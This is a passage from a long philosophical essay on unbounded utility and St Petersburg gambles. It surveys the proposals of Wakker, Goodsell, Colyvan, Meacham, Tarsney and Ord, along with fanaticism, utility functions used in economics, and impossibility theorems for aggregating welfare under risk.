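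Wakker's own solution is a condition called truncation-continuity. It involves capping an option, which means replacing every outcome better than some chosen outcome with that outcome. (The truncated gamble Xₙ instead replaces the later prizes with O.) Truncation-continuity requires that an option better than some option with finitely many outcomes still be better than it after a high enough cap. Similarly, an option worse than some option with finitely many outcomes must still be worse than it after a low enough minimum replaces every outcome below that minimum.

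This is how the condition fixes the value of the gamble with prizes of 1.5ⁿ.

1. Cap the prizes at 1.5ᵐ. The result is a finite gamble worth 3 − 2 × 0.75ᵐ, which approaches 3 as m grows but never reaches it.
2. The full gamble never gives less than a capped version, so by dominance its value is at least 3.
3. Suppose the agent valued it at 5. It would then be better than a sure outcome with utility 4, and truncation-continuity would require some capped version to be better than that outcome too. But every capped version is worth less than 3.
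4. The same argument rules out every value above 3, so the gamble is worth exactly 3.

If the sure outcome is only slightly worse than the uncapped gamble, the cap has to be fairly high. For example, the capped gamble is better than a sure outcome of 2.9 only if the cap is at least 1.5¹¹, or about 86.

X satisfies truncation-continuity, because it is better than every finite gamble and remains better than any particular one when the cap is high enough. X is excluded by another of Wakker's conditions, which requires every option to be exactly as good as some option with finitely many outcomes. Truncation-continuity is needed to exclude some gambles with unlimited gains and unlimited losses. Suppose an agent finds the gamble with utilities 1, −2, 7, −14 and so on exactly as good as O, and therefore better than a sure outcome with utility −1. Any cap limits the gains but leaves the losses unlimited,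 which makes the capped gamble worse than every sure outcome, so the gamble violates truncation-continuity.

With these two conditions, Wakker proves a version of Savage's theorem in which utility can be unbounded. He keeps three of Savage's first six postulates unchanged and applies the other three only to options with finitely many outcomes. A modified seventh postulate divides the states into finitely many events and compares options on each one. The agent still ranks every option the theory covers, and each of these options has finite expected utility. Wakker extends the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in the same way. In both theorems, the theory must cover the finite gambles and enough capped versions of each infinite gamble it includes, but it need not cover every admissible gamble.

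In *Utility need not be bounded*, Richard Kennaway revises Savage's theory, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes's advice to examine the limiting process that led to an infinity. Kennaway compares expected utility to the area under a curve. Mathematicians define area for simple curves, extend the definition by taking limits, and accept that some curves have no area rather than concluding that numbers must have an upper limit.

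Any agent that satisfies Savage's axioms also satisfies Kennaway's, with the same probabilities and utilities, but Kennaway's axioms also allow agents with unbounded utility. The theory includes X as what the post calls a "second-class" option, much as the area under a curve can be infinite. It excludes a version of X in which every other prize becomes a loss, because the expected utility would be 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which has no sum.

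One critic compared restricting the gambles to solving Arrow's other famous theorem, which says that no voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, by excluding the elections that cause problems. Kennaway answered that the new axioms exclude less than Savage's do. This is true of agents, since every agent that Savage allows is still allowed, but not of gambles. Savage's theory can cover every gamble that its states and outcomes can produce because it allows only agents with bounded utility.

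### A small chance of X

A restricted theory must exclude much more than X, because any gamble with a chance of X, however small, also has infinite expected utility. Suppose someone choosing between tea and coffee thinks there is a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance that a stranger will arrive with a ticket for X. Both drinks then come with a chance of X, so the theory can't rank them. Christiano himself argued that realistic agents who think unbounded utilities are possible should give some probability to facing such a gamble, which would make the expected utility of every decision infinite.

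The drinker might ignore the ticket because it is equally likely whichever option they choose. That is sensible, but it requires ranking two gambles that the theory excludes, and it doesn't work when a choice affects the probability. Wearing a seat belt, for example, makes a person slightly more likely to live long enough to meet the stranger.

To stay within the theory, the agent must give X a probability of exactly zero. It can still take every shortened version seriously. If the chance of receiving Xₙ is 1/2ⁿ, these chances are together worth

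1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2.

But if the chances shrink only in proportion to 1/n², the sum is infinite, even though X itself is not on the list. The probabilities the agent assigns must therefore fall fast enough as the prizes grow, and whether they do depends on how the agent forms its beliefs.

Admissible gambles stay admissible when the agent learns something. If the utilities in a gamble average 3, ignoring minus signs, then learning that an event with probability 1/1000 has happened can raise that average to at most 3,000. No evidence that had a positive probability can make it infinite. A commenter on the forum post *you can’t have both unbounded utility functions, and meaningful expected utility comparisons* thinks unbounded utility might work for an agent with a limited set of actions, none of which is a St Petersburg gamble now or after any later update.

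The guarantee doesn't hold in reverse. Someone who holds a ticket for X knows it will be worth some finite sum once the coin has been tossed. Every possible future decision about the ticket then falls within the theory, but the decision whether to accept the ticket now does not. In Christiano's more ordinary example, a person may face any of infinitely many decisions, each with only finitely many possible outcomes. How their parents raise them affects what they would do in every one of those decisions, so the parents already face an infinite mixture.

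### Whether preferences can set the limit

Another objection is that the restriction seems to have been chosen to avoid trouble. Which gambles are admissible depends on the agent's utility function. The original St Petersburg game is admissible for an agent with square-root utility but not for one that values every coin equally. If a gamble's prizes have no upper limit, some increasing utility function makes its expected utility infinite, so no such gamble is admissible for every agent. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* therefore notes that studying unbounded gambles requires specifying a class of utility functions for which all the expected values are finite.

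Wakker's theorem partly answers this. Its conditions refer only to the agent's preferences, so deciding which options the theory covers takes no separate calculation. If an agent's preferences over some set of options satisfy the conditions, every option in the set has a finite expected utility. But the theorem doesn't cover what an agent should do when offered an option outside the set, and it gives no reason for the agent to have no preference about that option. An agent that ranked X would violate the conditions, but that isn't an independent reason for it to stop.

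The restriction has a better justification than convenience. Most of the objectionable conclusions depend on ranking a gamble above all its own outcomes, and no admissible gamble ranks that way. If Lin's tickets were admissible, her trip to trade them could not be a sure loss. She would value a ticket now at the average of the values she expects to give it later, so if she were sure to reject the trade later, she would also reject it now. A theory based on averages therefore has a principled reason to exclude inadmissible gambles, because averaging doesn't work for them.

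### The dispute over infinite mixtures

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant and the decision theorist Nate Soares made similar points in reply to Christiano's proof. Garrabrant, who does not defend unbounded utility, thought that most or perhaps all of its problems arise when an agent's probabilities and utilities together give an infinite or undefined average. Unbounded utility seemed acceptable to him if extremely good and bad events are improbable enough. He pointed out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs finite mixtures but not arbitrary infinite ones. He did not propose banning every gamble with infinitely many outcomes.

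Soares thought Christiano had assumed, without listing it, that an agent must be able to rank every infinite mixture of gambles. He also suggested that a sound way of assigning probabilities might make long St Petersburg games much less likely than their simple descriptions imply.

Christiano agreed that his proof needs the assumption, and said it was even stronger than Soares had described, since the agent must have preferences over all probability distributions. He denied hiding it, because he had stated it at the start. He thought rejecting it was reasonable but doubted that this would save the theory, because his own uncertainty about the world already seemed to have the form of a St Petersburg gamble, at least for quantities such as the expected number of happy people. If so, an agent that cares about such quantities without limit can't exclude these gambles, because every choice it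 makes is one. Soares thought this was a good point and shifted his view a little, but he was not fully persuaded.

Christiano concluded from this that someone with unbounded utility should probably give up ranking probability distributions altogether. Soares was still confident in using probabilities and utilities for everyday problems, once he had divided the world into a small number of possible actions and outcomes. People normally decide this way, but that doesn't justify the method for an agent with unbounded utility, which has to leave some remote possibilities out of its finite list and has no guarantee that they matter less than the ones it keeps.

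Christiano also complained that the restriction leaves the agent with no preferences about X even in a thought experiment, which goes further than treating X as improbable. Soares replied that refusing to accept every infinite mixture as a possible state of belief did not stop him from thinking about St Petersburg games. He can think about them, but a theory that covers only admissible gambles gives no guidance on what to choose in them. Suppose an agent can choose between X and the same gamble with one extra unit of utility in every prize. The second gamble gives more however the coin lands, and hardly anyone would hesitate to take it. The restricted theory can't rank it above X, because both gambles are inadmissible.

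## The case for admitting every gamble and weakening the axioms

To prefer the second gamble, X + 1, to X, an agent needs a theory that ranks both. Admitting X conflicts with the full set of axioms, so such a theory must drop at least one.

Excluding X means claiming that no available option ever has infinite or undefined expected utility. Goodsell (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Unbounded Utility*, doubts that decision theory can establish this. If utility grows with the number of happy lives, the claim is partly about how many people there will be, which is a question about the physical world, like the total mass of gold in the universe.

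The philosophers Frank Hong and Martin Smith exclude X in another way. They hold that whatever a person knows has probability one, and that people know an upper limit on what any gamble will pay. Someone facing X would know, for instance, that a fair coin won't land tails a hundred times in a row. Goodsell replies with a gamble on where a dart lands. Unless the dart is certain to hit one of finitely many points, the board contains infinitely many separate regions, each with a positive chance of being hit. If hitting a region of probability p pays 1/p units of utility, each region adds 1 to the gamble's expected utility, so the total is infinite. Hong and Smith would have to show that nobody could ever face this gamble.

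### Goodsell's axioms

Goodsell's own theory admits every gamble. The thesis chapter *Decision theory unbound* sets it out, and *Noûs* published an article of the same name in 2024. The theory's options are bets on an endless series of coin tosses, and its axioms are as follows.

- Transitivity, together with the rule that every option is at least as good as itself.
- Completeness: of any two options, one is at least as good as the other.
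- Richness: every way of assigning outcomes to the possible results of the tosses is an option, so X is available.
- Unbounded utility: for every number, positive or negative, some outcome has that utility.
- Finite outcomes: every outcome has a finite utility, so nothing is infinitely good or bad.
- The Sure Thing Principle for a single event: if two options are equally good given the event, what they give when it doesn't happen decides which is better.
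- Stochastic dominance: if, for every outcome, one option is at least as likely as another to give something better than that outcome, it is at least as good. If it is more likely to do so for some outcome, it is better.

Stochastic dominance compares gambles by the probabilities of their outcomes rather than state by state. It implies that two gambles are equally good if they give the same utilities with the same probabilities, even if they use different coins or dice. It also implies state-by-state dominance. Together, the axioms imply independence for mixtures of two gambles and expected utility for finite gambles, so the theory agrees with von Neumann and Morgenstern in ordinary cases.

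The main omission is the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Goodsell shows why it must be dropped by comparing two versions of X that use the same coin tosses. One starts counting at the first toss and the other at the second. They offer the same chances of the same prizes, so they are equally good. Suppose the agent learns that, counting from the second toss, the first head took n tosses. The later version then pays exactly 2ⁿ. The earlier version pays 2 if the first toss was heads and 2ⁿ⁺¹ if it was tails, for an average of 2ⁿ + 1. The earlier version is therefore one unit better for every n, and the Countable Sure Thing Principle would imply that it is better overall. Goodsell concludes that when there are infinitely many cases, being better in every case does not imply being better overall. An agent that accepts this remains vulnerable to sure losses like Lin's.

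Goodsell's theory must also drop Archimedean continuity and Savage's seventh postulate, because the earlier proofs that X violates them use only premises that the theory keeps.

### Proving that the axioms are consistent

Because unbounded utility has led to so many contradictions, its defenders need to know that these axioms are consistent. Goodsell proves that they are by constructing a ranking that satisfies them all.

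1. Choose a number t. In any gamble, replace every utility above t with t and every utility below −t with −t. The result always has a finite average.
2. Count gamble A as at least as good as gamble B if, from some t onwards, A's average is always at least as high as B's.
3. Check the axioms. In a finite gamble, a large enough t changes nothing, so the ranking agrees with expected utility. At each t, the average of a mixture is the weighted average of its parts, which gives independence. Moving probability from worse outcomes to better ones raises the average at every large enough t, which gives stochastic dominance.

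When t is 1,024, X averages 11 and X + 1 averages about 11.998. The gap approaches 1 as t grows, so X + 1 is better than X. X's average grows without limit, so X is better than every sure outcome.

This ranking is incomplete because two gambles can keep overtaking each other as t grows. To complete it, Goodsell uses an ultrafilter, a rule for deciding which sets of values of t count as large. Of any set and its complement, exactly one is large. Any two large sets overlap in a large set, any set that contains a large set is large, and no set with an upper limit is large. A is then at least as good as B if A's average is at least as high as B's on a large set of values of t. The axiom of choice guarantees that such an ultrafilter exists, but nobody can write one down in full. The proof therefore shows that a complete ranking is possible but doesn't supply one that an agent could use.

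### A gamble that could be worth anything

Goodsell's axioms do not settle the value of some symmetric gambles. Suppose the stake is 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ, for each positive whole number n, and a fair coin then determines whether the agent gains or loses that amount. The axioms allow this gamble to be exactly as good as any given outcome, better than all outcomes, or worse than all of them, even though it seems to be worth nothing because its gains and losses mirror each other.

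If the limit on gains is always 1,024 times the limit on losses, the gains include ten more doublings than the losses. Each extra doubling adds 1/2 to the average, so the average is always 5. The resulting ranking makes the gamble exactly as good as a sure 5 and still satisfies every axiom. Goodsell considers a further axiom, under which changing the sign of every utility reverses all preferences, and shows that it is consistent with the rest of the theory. This axiom would force the gamble's value to be zero.

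The axioms don't imply that the agent ranks all gambles with a finite expected utility by that number. A gamble that pays n units if the first head comes on toss n has expected utility 2. Its average is about 1.998 when t is 10 and stays below 2 for every t, so the ranking just described puts the gamble below a sure 2. Goodsell also constructs a ranking that makes them equal, so the axioms don't settle how the two compare. Goodsell is wary of adding the expected utility formula as an axiom, because summing infinitely many contributions resembles the step from the finite Sure Thing Principle to the countable one. The restricted theory has the advantage here, since it keeps the formula for every gamble it admits.

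### Comparing gambles without giving them values

In 2008, the philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed a more direct way to rank X + 1 above X. His relative expectation theory subtracts one option's utility from the other's in each state and averages the differences. It doesn't assign a value to either gamble, so the infinite sums never arise. X + 1 gives one unit more than X no matter which toss lands the first head, so the average difference is 1 and X + 1 is better. Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory* explains and extends Colyvan's theory.

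Relative expectation theory can't rank the two gambles if they use different coins. Sometimes the first coin takes longer to land heads and sometimes the second does, and the differences in each direction have an infinite average. Yet using different coins hardly seems a reason to hesitate over an extra unit. The theory also doesn't apply when the agent's choice affects the probabilities of the states, as when a friend who hears about a bet picks a coin that favours it.

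Meacham avoids both problems by matching results by rank instead of by state. This means ordering each gamble's possible results from worst to best, then comparing the worst half of one gamble with the worst half of the other, the next quarter with the next quarter, and so on.

| Part of the probability, from worst to best | X | X + 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| first 1/2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| next 1/4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
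| next 1/8 | 8 | 9 | 1 |

The average difference is 1 whichever coins the gambles use. Meacham calls the theory difference minimising because this arrangement makes the total gap between the two gambles as small as possible. When the differences still include infinite gains and infinite losses, Meacham borrows the philosopher Kenny Easwaran's technique of counting only differences up to a certain size and then letting that size grow. The theory still cannot compare the mirrored gamble above with a sure zero, so it permits either choice.

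Meacham's theory respects stochastic dominance because it depends only on utilities and their probabilities. This has a strange consequence for double-or-nothing bets. Suppose the agent holds X and, after the coin has landed, a second fair coin will either double the prize or cancel it. This bet is fair whatever X pays. But X with the bet attached pays nothing half the time and otherwise 4, 8, 16 and so on, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Plain X has the same chances of those larger prizes but pays 2 instead of nothing, so it is better by one unit on average. Meacham accepts this and says that adding a fair bet to each result leaves a gamble's value unchanged only when finitely many results are involved.

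### Equal chances and unequal value

Colyvan's state-by-state comparison and Meacham's comparison by rank conflict, though they seem to be two versions of one idea. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2009 that an agent with a complete ranking can't accept both of the principles behind them. Meacham gives a short version of their proof, which uses two variants of X with a second fair coin.

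In variant D, the second coin doubles X's prize on heads and replaces the prize with 2 on tails. Variant E does the reverse. Each variant gives 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, exactly as X does.

| First head on | X | D (heads / tails) | E (heads / tails) | D and E together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toss 1 | 2 | 4 / 2 | 2 / 4 | 6 |
| toss 2 | 4 | 8 / 2 | 2 / 8 | 10 |
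| toss 3 | 8 | 16 / 2 | 2 / 16 | 18 |

Together, D and E always yield two units more than two copies of X. Suppose that gambles with the same chances of the same utilities are equally good, so that D, E and X are equally good, and that exchanging one gamble for an equally good one is worth nothing. Then exchanging X for D or for E is worth nothing. Making both exchanges should also be worth nothing, but it brings a sure gain of two units.

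If an agent ranks every pair of gambles and keeps the principle about exchanges, it must therefore prefer D or E to X, although all three offer identical chances. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane accept this and give up the principle that gambles with identical chances are equally good. Meacham thinks that principle is more certain than any argument against it. If someone cares only about money, only the possible sums and their probabilities seem relevant to a choice.

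Meacham avoids the proof's conclusion by leaving some gambles unranked. Exchanging X for D involves infinite expected gains and infinite expected losses, so the agent prefers neither the exchange nor doing nothing. The same is true of exchanging E for X. This doesn't make the two exchanges equally good, and the first always yields two units more than the second. Goodsell's axioms include completeness, which rules out this reply, and Goodsell instead rejects the principle about exchanges.

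That principle would have been useful, because Goodsell shows that a slightly stronger form of it, combined with a few weak axioms, implies the Sure Thing Principle and much of expected utility theory. But it also assumes that for any two options there is a third that yields the sum of their utilities in every state. A person who can go swimming and can go shopping may have no option that is guaranteed to produce the utility of both. An agent can act without this assumption but can hardly explain why D should be better than X when their chances are identical. I would give up the principle about exchanges first.

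### Background uncertainty

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2020) keeps stochastic dominance and drops almost every other requirement. On this view, an option is irrational only if some other option stochastically dominates it. X + 1 dominates X, so the agent must not choose X when X + 1 is available. But X doesn't dominate a sure 5, because the sure 5 is more likely to give at least 5, so the agent may choose either.

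The rule seems far too weak. It allows someone to take a sure 1 over an even chance of 3 or nothing, and to make much sillier choices. Tarsney answers that people who care about the total value in the world are very uncertain about that total whatever they choose, and that this uncertainty changes which options dominate.

For example, suppose the value of everything else in the world is an uncertain whole number. Zero is the most likely value, and each step away from zero in either direction is 10% less likely than the one before. The total value is this number plus the result of the agent's choice.

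| Option | Chance of a total of at least 1 | Chance of a total of at least 3 |
|---|---|---|
| sure 1 | 52.6% | 42.6% |
| even chance of 3 or nothing | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| one-in-a-million chance of 1.5 million | 47.4% | 38.4% |

The even chance now does better at these two levels and at every other, so the agent must prefer it to the sure 1. The long shot also has an expected utility of 1.5, but it doesn't dominate the sure 1, so the agent may refuse it. X doesn't dominate a sure 5 either. The total has a 30% chance of being below zero with X and a 28% chance with the 5, so the agent may keep the 5.

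Tarsney proves that enough background uncertainty makes any option with a higher expected value dominant, but that much more uncertainty is needed when the advantage comes from tiny chances of huge payoffs. The line between sensible gambles and long shots therefore depends on how uncertain the agent is about matters it can't affect. This theory also permits the agent to refuse X but gives it no reason to. An agent that preferred some sure good to every small enough chance of a prize would no longer have unbounded utility.

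### An infinite value for X

Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) keeps the idea that every option has a value, but uses hyperreal numbers to measure it. The hyperreals extend the real numbers with infinite numbers and with infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. The usual rules of arithmetic still apply, so doubling an infinite number gives a larger one. Each hyperreal is represented by an endless sequence of real numbers. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number called ω. An ultrafilter again determines when two sequences represent the same number.

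Ord's rule for a gamble whose utilities are positive whole numbers goes through them in order, multiplies each by its probability and keeps a running total. The sequence of running totals represents the gamble's value. X adds 1 to the total at utilities 2, 4, 8 and so on, and nothing elsewhere, so the sequence begins

0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, ….

After utility N, the total is log₂ N rounded down, so the value of X is log₂ ω rounded down, or L for short. L is infinite but smaller than any ordinary fraction of ω.

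A gamble that gives X with probability p and O otherwise is worth p × L. An even chance of X is therefore worth L/2, which is less than L by an infinite amount, so the agent prefers X for certain. A theory with only one infinite value would treat the two as equally good.

The same formula shows where Archimedean continuity fails. The axiom requires some chance p of X to be worth less than G, which has utility 1. But p × L is less than 1 only if p is less than 1/L, which is infinitesimal. A one-in-a-trillion chance is worth L divided by a trillion, which is still infinite. Continuity also fails for outcomes better than X, because any ordinary chance of an outcome worth ω is better than getting X for certain.

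Ord suggests either giving up the continuity axiom or allowing infinitesimal probabilities in it. In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) do the second, using the surreal numbers, another system that includes infinite and infinitesimal numbers. They prove a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in which continuity holds for surreal probabilities. Their theorem covers only finitely many states, so it doesn't apply to X. The revised axiom is also much weaker than the original. It implies that an infinitesimal chance of X may be worth refusing, but the chances we get from coins, dice and ordinary evidence are real numbers.

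Ord's rule does not always rank X + 1, whose prizes are 3, 5, 9 and so on, above X. When the running total includes utilities up to 1,025, it is about 11 for X + 1 and 10 for X. When it stops at 1,024, it includes the tenth prize of X but not that of X + 1, so it is 10 for X and about 9.998 for X + 1. X is likewise ahead at every power of two. Whether X + 1 is worth more than X therefore depends on whether the powers of two are a large set under the chosen ultrafilter, as they are under some ultrafilters.

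Ord recognises that shifting or stretching a gamble's utilities causes difficulties, and proposes a remedy similar to Meacham's. The revised rule adds up the results from worst to best across the whole range of probability, stopping an infinitesimal distance 1/ω from the end. X + 1 is then worth 1 − 1/ω more than X whatever the ultrafilter. Ord hopes this will make value proportional to both utility and probability, but the double-or-nothing bet shows that it can't. If it did, doubling every prize of X would double its value, and an even chance of the doubled gamble would halve that, so the bet would be worth the same as X. But by stochastic dominance, the bet is worse than X. Goodsell makes the same point against any theory that includes stochastic dominance.

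### A life exactly as good as X

Russell and Isaacs argued that no sure outcome could be exactly as good as X, even if exotic numbers are allowed, but Ord's theory seems to supply one. Ord values an endless stream of good things by the same method of running totals. An endless life could have one unit of utility on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and none on other days. Its total after N days would be log₂ N rounded down, so under the original rule this life would be worth exactly L.

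The agent should therefore be willing to trade this life for X, although X always yields a finite amount and the life contains infinitely many good days. Ord admits that the agent would regret the trade.

Ord's best guess is that we must abandon one version of the sure-thing principle, which says that a gamble is never worth more than every one of its possible outcomes. That principle already fails for anyone who ranks X above each of its finite prizes. To make the sparse life exactly as good as X, Ord must reject something stronger, the dominance principle, which implies that the life is better because it does better than X in every state.

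Ord mentions that dominance can be kept here by denying that any sure outcome has a value like L. X would then rank above every finite outcome and below every infinite one, and L would only mark X's place among gambles. This fits Russell and Isaacs's argument, which is about sure outcomes, not labels for gambles. But Ord also wants to use these numbers for endless futures, where sparse streams like this one arise naturally, and regards the restriction as a serious drawback.

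### Putting any chance of X first

Goodsell, Colyvan, Meacham and Ord disagree about completeness, exchanges and infinite values, but under all four theories an agent prefers any chance of X to any sure finite good. In Goodsell's theory, this follows from dominance and transitivity. In Colyvan's and Meacham's theories, a chance of X has an infinite average advantage over the sure good. In Ord's theory, p × L is infinite for every ordinary probability p.

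An agent that considers only admissible gambles can refuse any particular one if the chance of playing it is small enough. But once X is an option, no chance of playing it is too small, and the agent would give up the survival of humanity for a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

This affects ordinary decisions. The restricted theory couldn't rank tea against coffee if a stranger might arrive with a ticket for X after either drink. Goodsell's theory can, because the Sure Thing Principle lets the agent ignore the stranger when the chance of a visit is the same for both drinks. But if tea makes the visit more likely by even one part in 10¹⁰⁰, the agent must choose tea, however much it prefers the taste of coffee. Taste, health and money would matter only when the chances were exactly equal, which they rarely are.

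Ord accepts that the theory is fanatical in this sense, and adds that large enough finite prizes cause similar trouble. Ord tentatively suggests limiting what morality demands, so that a person is permitted to choose an option that isn't the best. This could excuse someone who keeps a long and happy life instead of staking it on X. It doesn't help an agent that wants to do what is best by its own preferences, because the theory still ranks the tiny chance of X above the life.

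## Choosing a utility function for an agent

An agent with unbounded utility avoids most of these problems if it never faces a gamble of infinite or undefined value. Whether it faces one depends on its beliefs as well as its utility function. An economist who builds a model chooses both and can check that no such gamble arises. But an agent that cares about everyone who will ever live can't choose how large the future might be, and an artificial agent that learns may come to consider possibilities its designers never thought of.

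### Economic models

Economists mostly use three families of utility function. The first is the logarithm, log w, where w is wealth. The second is the power family, w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ is a positive number other than 1 that measures risk aversion. For example, γ = 1/2 gives twice the square root of w, and γ = 2 gives −1/w. The third is the exponential family, −e^(−ax), where x is a gain or loss and risk aversion increases with a.

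| Utility | Ceiling? | Floor? | A safe gamble | An unsafe gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log w | no | no | the logarithm of wealth follows a bell curve | any chance of losing everything |
| √w | no | yes | the chance of getting more than w is 1/w | the chance of getting more than w is 1/√w |
| −1/w | yes | no | wealth never falls below one euro | wealth is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100,000 euros |
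| −e^(−ax) | yes | no | gains and losses follow a bell curve | they follow a bell curve of uncertain width |

Exponential utility and normally distributed returns are a popular combination because they give a simple formula for the certainty equivalent. If the returns have mean m and variance s², it is m − as²/2, where a is the investor's risk aversion. For example, an investor with a = 0.0001 per euro values an investment with a mean of 1,000 euros and a standard deviation of 2,000 euros the same as a sure 800 euros. Both the possible losses and the harm they do are unbounded, but expected utility is still finite because the chance of a loss L falls roughly like e^(−L²/2s²), while the harm grows only like e^(aL).

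This depends on knowing the variance. Suppose the same investor measures money in units of 10,000 euros, so that a = 1, and expects a mean return of zero. The investor thinks the variance is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible bell curve gives a finite expected utility, but the first six contribute about −0.8, −0.7, −0.9, −3.4, −93 and −139,000 to the total, which is minus infinity. Estimating an unknown variance from past returns in the usual way has the same effect, because the resulting distribution (Student's t) makes large losses much more likely than any bell curve does.

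The other unsafe gambles in the table are just as ordinary. For −1/w, the range from 25,000 to 50,000 euros contributes as much disutility as the range from 50,000 to 100,000, because it is half as likely and twice as bad. The same holds for each successive halving toward zero, so the total disutility is infinite. An agent with this utility function would therefore rather have one cent for certain. With the logarithm, a one-in-a-billion risk of losing everything is enough to produce the same preference.

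Large gains cause fewer problems for risk-averse agents. If their utility is finite at zero, any gamble over gains with a finite mean has finite expected utility. Square-root utility can also handle some gambles with an infinite mean. If the chance of getting more than w units is 1/w for every w above 1, the average of √w is 2, so the gamble is worth 4 units. But if the chance is 1/√w, quadrupling w halves the chance and doubles the utility, so expected utility is infinite. Shrinking the prizes doesn't always make it finite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* points out that an agent with logarithmic utility would prefer Menger's gamble to any sure sum, even if every prize were cut to a tiny fraction of its size. Dividing every prize by a million lowers its logarithm by only about 14, which leaves expected utility infinite.

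If x is total wealth and can't fall below zero, exponential utility, −e^(−ax), always lies between −1 and 0, so every gamble has a finite expected utility. But it makes the agent extremely cautious about large sums. With a = 0.0001 per euro, the agent prefers a sure 7,000 euros to an even chance of nothing or a fortune, however large. An economist who studies ordinary insurance or investment can reasonably keep an unbounded function, as long as the distribution of returns gives a finite expected utility.

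### How large might the future be?

An agent that aims at total welfare usually counts each good life equally. Beckstead and Thomas note that the best-supported versions of utilitarianism combine this equal weighting with expected value and so are reckless about creating good lives. A reckless agent faces a gamble of infinite value only if it also has suitable beliefs about the future.

In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson (2022) argues that reasonable people already have such beliefs. In the model, humanity spreads into isolated groups, perhaps around distant stars. Each group may die out or found another, and founding is at least as likely as dying out. If the two are equally likely, the probability that the groups' combined lifetimes exceed v years shrinks only in proportion to 1/√v. Each fourfold increase in the total halves this probability, so the contribution to the expected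 total doubles. Life in these groups might be good or bad on average, so the expected value combines an infinite gain with an infinite loss and is undefined.

The assumption about growth is important. If each group founded 0.99 others on average, one group would lead to an expected total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 groups. But if an agent is certain only that the average is below 1, and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, the expected total is infinite, because averages very close to 1 contribute so much.

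Wilkinson accepts that endless growth may be physically impossible, but replies that we don't know it is. If there is any chance that a model with endless growth is right, the overall expected value is undefined. An agent then can't use expected value to rank even two breakfast cereals that have exactly the same effect on the future. The argument is convincing for an agent that gives some probability to every hypothesis it can't rule out. An agent that assigns zero probability to endless growth avoids this problem, but no observation could then persuade it that growth is endless.

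Wilkinson extends expected value theory to deal with such cases, and also considers an agent that is risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses. For example, its utility could be log(1 + v) for v units of good and −log(1 + v) for v units of bad. Logarithms grow so slowly that expected utility is finite in Wilkinson's model, but a small chance of much faster growth would make it infinite or undefined again. The utility function must have both a ceiling and a floor to keep expected utility finite whatever the agent believes.

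### Four principles that conflict

Bounding the utility of total welfare seems to mean giving up principles that make total welfare an attractive aim. Two theorems show that an agent with unbounded utility can't keep all of these principles either. The theorems use the following conditions.

- Stochastic dominance: the axiom in Goodsell's decision theory that compares gambles by their chances of beating each outcome.
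- Impartiality: replacing one person with another who has the same level of welfare doesn't make an outcome better or worse.
- Anteriority: two gambles are equally good if each possible person has the same chance of existing in both, and the same chances of each level of welfare if they exist.
- Separability: if one gamble is better than another, it is still better when the same background, certain or uncertain, is added to both.

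*A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation* (Goodsell 2020; published in *Analysis*, 2021) shows that the first three conflict. In its example, God tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, which takes n tosses, and then presses either a red button or a blue one, with equal probability. Someone on Saturn has already set the blue button to create 2ⁿ people there. You must set one of the buttons to create 2ⁿ people on Jupiter. Everyone created will have an equally happy life.

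If you choose red, God creates either the people on Jupiter or the people on Saturn. If you choose blue, God creates both groups or neither. Each possible person has the same chance of existing either way, so anteriority implies that the choices are equally good. But impartiality implies that only the number of people matters.

| Number of people created | Chance if you choose red | Chance if you choose blue |
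|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The two columns match from four people onwards. So if two extra happy people are better than none, red is better by stochastic dominance, which contradicts anteriority. If the lives would be terrible, blue is better, which also contradicts anteriority. If the number of tosses were limited, blue would offer a small chance of a population twice as large as any that red could produce, which could make up for its 50% chance of creating nobody. Without a limit, there is no largest population, so blue has no such compensating chance.

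The proof needs only that two extra lives make a difference, not that utility is unbounded, so bounding total utility doesn't restore anteriority. For example, if the utility of L lives is L/(L + 1000), red is better by half the utility of two lives, or about 0.001.

Goodsell thinks we should reject anteriority. What someone on Saturn has done then affects which button you should choose, even though you can't affect Saturn and no possible person has a better chance either way. The philosopher Derek Parfit raised the Egyptology objection against the view that we should judge outcomes by average welfare, and Goodsell concludes that it isn't decisive against that view. The same reply can help defend a ceiling on total utility, because if facts about places we can't affect may matter, facts about ancient Egypt may too.

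A weaker form of anteriority, which covers only gambles with finitely many possible people, is consistent with the other principles in the proof. But it still causes problems if a single life can be good without limit. Suppose Ann and Bob both get welfare 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ. Giving them D and E, the linked variants of X, would leave each person's chances the same but always raise the total by two units. Goodsell later proved that weak anteriority is consistent if each person's utility is bounded, although the total can still grow without limit as the number of people grows.

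### What a ceiling on welfare gives up

Russell (2023) proves a similar result in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, showing that separability conflicts with stochastic dominance and compensation, the principle that enough extra good in one place can make up for a loss in another. Impartiality implies compensation, because people could live in either place.

Russell adapts the proof that an agent can't both treat gambles as equally good whenever they give the same probabilities to the same outcomes and treat every exchange between equally good gambles as worthless. Let W create 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Two other gambles each create 1, 3, 7 and so on happy lives with the same probabilities, so W is better than either. By separability, one W here and another in a distant galaxy are better than one of the inferior gambles here and the other there.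 But a second coin can link the inferior gambles so that together they always create exactly as many lives as two copies of W.

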